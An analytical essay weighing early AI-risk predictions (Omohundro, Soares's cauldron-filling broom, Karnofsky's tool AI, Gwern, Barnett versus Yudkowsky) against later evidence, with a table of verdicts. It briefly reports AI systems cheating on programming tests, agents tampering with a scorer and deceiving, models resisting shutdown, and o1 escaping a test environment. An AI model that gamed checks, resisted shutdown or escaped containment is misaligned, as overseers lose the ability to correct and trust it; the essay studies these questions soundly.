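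The goal is less modest than it looks, because the broom can always become a little more certain that the cauldron is full, even after filling it. Suppose it is 99.9 percent sure, and one more bucket would raise this to 99.95 percent. The bucket adds 0.0005 to the broom's expected score and subtracts nothing, so the broom fetches it. If the same bucket brought a 1 percent chance of a flood, Mickey's fuller list would subtract 0.1 for that risk, which is 200 times the gain, and the broom would stop.

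Like Omohundro's chess robot, the broom also has a reason to avoid being switched off. Soares tried giving it a point for being suspended once somebody presses a button. The broom would then try to get the button pressed, or to prevent it, depending on which goal was easier. His next attempt added a correction to the score for being suspended:

θ = (best expected score from filling) − (best expected score from being suspended)

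With this correction, the broom expects the same score either way, so it has no reason to touch the button or to protect it. If someone proposed a software update that deleted the code connecting the button, the broom would approve it.

### Why language models don't flood the room

A commenter on LessWrong's copy of *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?* asked whether anybody still expected this failure. The commenter wrote that, with a few small advances on the technology of 2023, a robot running on a language model could be told to fill the cauldron and would do so without flooding the room or killing anyone, and would stop if asked. The commenter rejected the reply that such trouble begins only with superintelligence, saying that Soares's story was about the difficulty of giving a generally intelligent system any common-sense goal. If the story were right, the commenter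 argued, GPT-4 should already have been making many silly mistakes by taking instructions too literally, which it mostly did not.

Another commenter explained that "Fill the cauldron" means to make it full enough, so a system that floods the room to be certain has misunderstood the instruction. A language model learns what such phrases mean by imitating people who use them, and instruction tuning then trains it to respond accordingly, so nobody has to write the list of penalties.

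Soares anticipated part of this answer in the notes to his talk, where he warned against confusing a system's model of the world with its objective. The broom might learn everything about what Mickey means by "fill" and use that knowledge only to raise the score it already had. This is true of the broom because the programmer wrote its objective separately. It is less clear that a language model has an objective separate from its model of the world.

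The example has held up better as a description of training with automatic checks. A check that gives 1 if a program passes its tests and 0 if it fails closely resembles Mickey's score, because it leaves out nearly everything else the developer wants. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tests fits this description, as do the July 2026 agents, which kept working on the scorer long after they had passing answers, much as the broom kept fetching water. Soares also stressed that the broom never rebels and that its fault is pursuing its objective too well. So when Fernández-Macías calls the July incident obedience rather than rebellion, he is describing roughly the kind of accident Soares warned about.

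The evidence on shutdown is mixed. Some models resisted shutdown in Palisade's tests, as Soares would have expected, but a plain instruction to allow it removed almost all of the resistance in GPT-5 and o3, without any correction term.

### Understanding, specifying and caring

Barnett (2023) argued in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more hopeful. His argument separates three achievements, and an old parable of Yudkowsky's helps to distinguish them. In the parable, a man whose mother is in a burning building wishes for her to be far from its centre, and a genie grants the wish by throwing her out of the building.

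A system *understands* the wish if it knows that she should come out unhurt. People have *specified* the wish if they have a function that ranks the possible outcomes about as they would, with a safe rescue far above a fatal fall. The system *cares* if it acts to bring about highly ranked outcomes.

Barnett accepted that MIRI had always expected advanced AI to understand people, and he didn't claim that GPT-4 cared. His point was about specification. A system that merely understands might lie or stay silent, but anyone could ask GPT-4 which of two outcomes was better and usually get a sensible answer. He argued that MIRI had expected this to be difficult, and cited a 2016 paper in which Soares wrote that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task".

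In the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Yudkowsky objected that at no point since 1996 had he thought a superintelligence would struggle to predict what people approve of. He argued that human values are complicated, so an AI's preferences would have to capture a lot, and that getting an AI to predict those values is a different and easier task. Barnett replied that he had never said Yudkowsky expected a superintelligence to struggle with such predictions.

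In trying to state the remaining disagreement, one participant said that if human values are complicated, a programmer has little hope of giving them to an AI by luck, but a short program can now say "ask GPT what's good" instead of describing them in full. An opponent answered that "phone a random person and ask what's good" is just as short, and that nobody thinks that solves alignment. Others pointed out that a stranger is slow to consult and knows nothing of the situation, while a language model could be part of the system that makes the decision. That is an advantage, but the system still has to act on the model's answer.

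The strongest criticism of MIRI was about timing. A participant accused Yudkowsky of having expected AI to grasp human concepts only after it became superintelligent, or very slightly before. Barnett found some support for this in Yudkowsky's 2010 praise for someone's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding an English sentence. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, later admitted that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted that AI would become this skilled with language before it could match people at general science. The timing matters in practice because an AI that understands people while it is still weak can help researchers with alignment, and that help would come too late if AI understood people only once it was superintelligent.

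One answer to the charge was that the success of deep learning, which trains large neural networks, should make people more pessimistic overall because nobody can read such a network's reasoning. On this view, language models were only a small reason for hope, since a safe system should value things like having little impact and accepting correction, and the training text doesn't contain such values because people don't hold them. A critic replied that people do write about these ideas, so a model could learn them well enough to help define the goal.

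The July incident supports MIRI's distinction between understanding and caring, since at least one agent knew it was going beyond its instructions and carried on. But Barnett had predicted only that near-future systems wouldn't fail badly at tasks like filling a cauldron, and for ordinary requests he has mostly been right. A year later, he regretted his careless wording but stood by his main point, that language models usually do what their users mean.

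Vojta Kovařík, who took MIRI's side, offered a more useful standard than either. He thought that current models did care about people's preferences, and that the problem was to make powerful systems care *robustly*, even after someone connects them to a working successor of AutoGPT and lets them run for a long time. OpenAI's agents ran under roughly those conditions in 2026 and did badly. Kovařík also said he would change his mind if there were a language model that users couldn't jailbreak even without extra filters on its inputs and outputs.

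People disagree about how robust the caring has to be. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith compares AI motives with image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes no person would make. He is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares that AI with strange motives might behave safely, but he thinks relying on this is extremely dangerous once such AI is smarter than people.

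### The predictions at two dates

Some authors made more than one claim, and the claims have had different fates. "Untested" marks those about AI more intelligent than people.

| Author | Claim | What would count against it | Result in 2023 | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omohundro | Advanced AI with goals will avoid shutdown and gather resources unless designers counteract this | Capable goal-directed systems ignore easy ways to do so, although nobody trained them to | Hardly tested | Mixed |
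| Bostrom | Superintelligent agents with very different goals would seek power, perhaps catastrophically | Such systems accept correction without any special design | Untested | Untested |
| Karnofsky | AGI could work as a tool | Developers can't separate planning from acting | Supported so far | Supported so far |
| Karnofsky | A tool should be the default picture of AGI | Developers build their most general systems to act | Looked right | Looks wrong |
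| Yudkowsky | A planner smarter than people would share many of an agent's dangers | Developers build one that is reliable without special work on safety | Untested | Untested |
| Gwern | Competition will turn tools into agents | Systems that only advise do as well on hard tasks, and firms free to drop human review keep it | Early signs | Supported in software, open elsewhere |
| Gwern | Systems that can't act will be less intelligent | Systems that learn only from fixed data match those that learn by acting | Looked wrong | Mixed |
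| Drexler | Many bounded services could replace one general agent | Single general systems with lasting goals displace them | Mixed | Mixed |
| Soares | A general system with a simple goal will go to extremes | General systems handle ordinary requests with ordinary restraint | Looked wrong for chatbots | Mixed, and untested for superintelligence |

Omohundro's prediction holds up better than the shutdown experiments might suggest. Those experiments found little sign that models wanted to survive, but his prediction never depended on such a desire. However, clear instructions easily stopped most of the models from resisting shutdown, which does count against him. He could call those instructions a designer's countermeasure, but he had made the drives sound harder to remove.

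The two verdicts on Karnofsky are compatible. Without its scaffolding, a current model is still a chatbot, so developers can leave out the ability to act, but they have mostly chosen to include it. Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'*, correctly argued the narrower point that tools weren't the obvious design, and listed researchers from John McCarthy to Demis Hassabis who hadn't proposed them.

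Gwern's claim about intelligence looks somewhat stronger than it did in 2023, because developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning. But they still start with a model that learned by predicting text, and they have changed many other things, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from acting. The evidence for Drexler's prediction is mixed, because one general model now does jobs he would have given to separate services, but many companies confine it to a few steps in a fixed workflow.

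The untested claims could still be true. *MIRI Technical Research Agenda* extends Omohundro's reasoning to superintelligent agents and predicts that they would have reason to deceive their operators. The July agents deceived or tried to deceive, but people found and stopped them. This shows how such behaviour can begin, but it is little evidence of what would happen if the agents were more capable than everyone opposing them.

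### What a late success is worth

Gwern wrote in 2016 that tools would turn into agents but didn't say when. Without a date, the forecast is hard to refute, because if it hasn't come true it may only be late. It could have failed in principle if firms had tried agents and found no advantage in them. Herd allowed for something close to this when he wrote that the near-term advantage might be huge or "so tiny it's essentially not used".

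A success of this kind should still change people's minds a little. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that competition pushes developers strongly toward agents, as Gwern argued, or that agents are just one of many products companies try. Useful agents might have a 90 percent chance of appearing within ten years if Gwern is right, and a 60 percent chance otherwise. When they appear, the odds in his favour rise from even to 3 to 2. If he had also named the year, and the chance of agents appearing that year was 45 percent on his account and 5 percent on the other, the odds would have risen to 9 to 1. The numbers are invented, but they show why a correct forecast is stronger evidence when it includes a date.

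Herd made a somewhat riskier prediction. After AutoGPT disappointed its users, he wrote that one quick public attempt was a poor reason to expect similar agents to fail for long. Within three years, agents were doing long programming jobs. He could think of only one plausible future in which developers left tool AI as it was, and in that future somebody used powerful tools to make building agents impossible.

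In West's 2023 discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, said he would count himself "very wrong" if, five years later, in April 2028, the most advanced systems were still basically autocomplete and could neither take long series of actions without people nor learn while in use, unless the reason was that people had agreed to slow down. Long series of actions are already routine in programming, so he has almost certainly passed this test. In the same comment, he wrote that AI was heading toward almost exactly the kind of agentic AGI that MIRI had feared. Passing the test doesn't show that this forecast was right, because a system could take a thousand steps on a user's errand without being that kind of AGI.

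### Description or prediction

Some of the people who called AI a mere tool in 2023 were describing the AI of the time, not forecasting. The commenter who argued with Gwern wrote that AI was "so far" just a technology and claimed to be very uncertain about the future. That description was fair given what the commenter meant by agency, and the agents of 2026 don't refute it, because it was about AI in 2023. It also gave nobody a reason to plan for a future without agents.

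Others did make predictions. Karnofsky's default picture was one, and he seems to have moved away from it, since a participant in West's discussion said Karnofsky's views had changed a lot since 2012. Farrell and colleagues predicted that making language models larger would not turn them into real agents. That prediction is harder to judge, because developers have also changed how they train the models and what they connect them to.

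Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the question in 2025 and treated the behaviour of present systems as evidence about future ones. *Aren't AIs just tools?* mentions o1's escape from its test environment and an OpenAI model that thought of getting a person to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out.

*Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* rejects such evidence. It compares current AIs to gorillas, whose brains are impressive but won't teach anyone how to win a debate about moral philosophy against a person. If that is right, neither ChatGPT's good behaviour in 2023 nor the attack on Hugging Face shows whether the early theorists were right. Anyone who does count the attack as evidence for them must also count, as evidence against them, the millions of ordinary requests that language models carried out with common sense.
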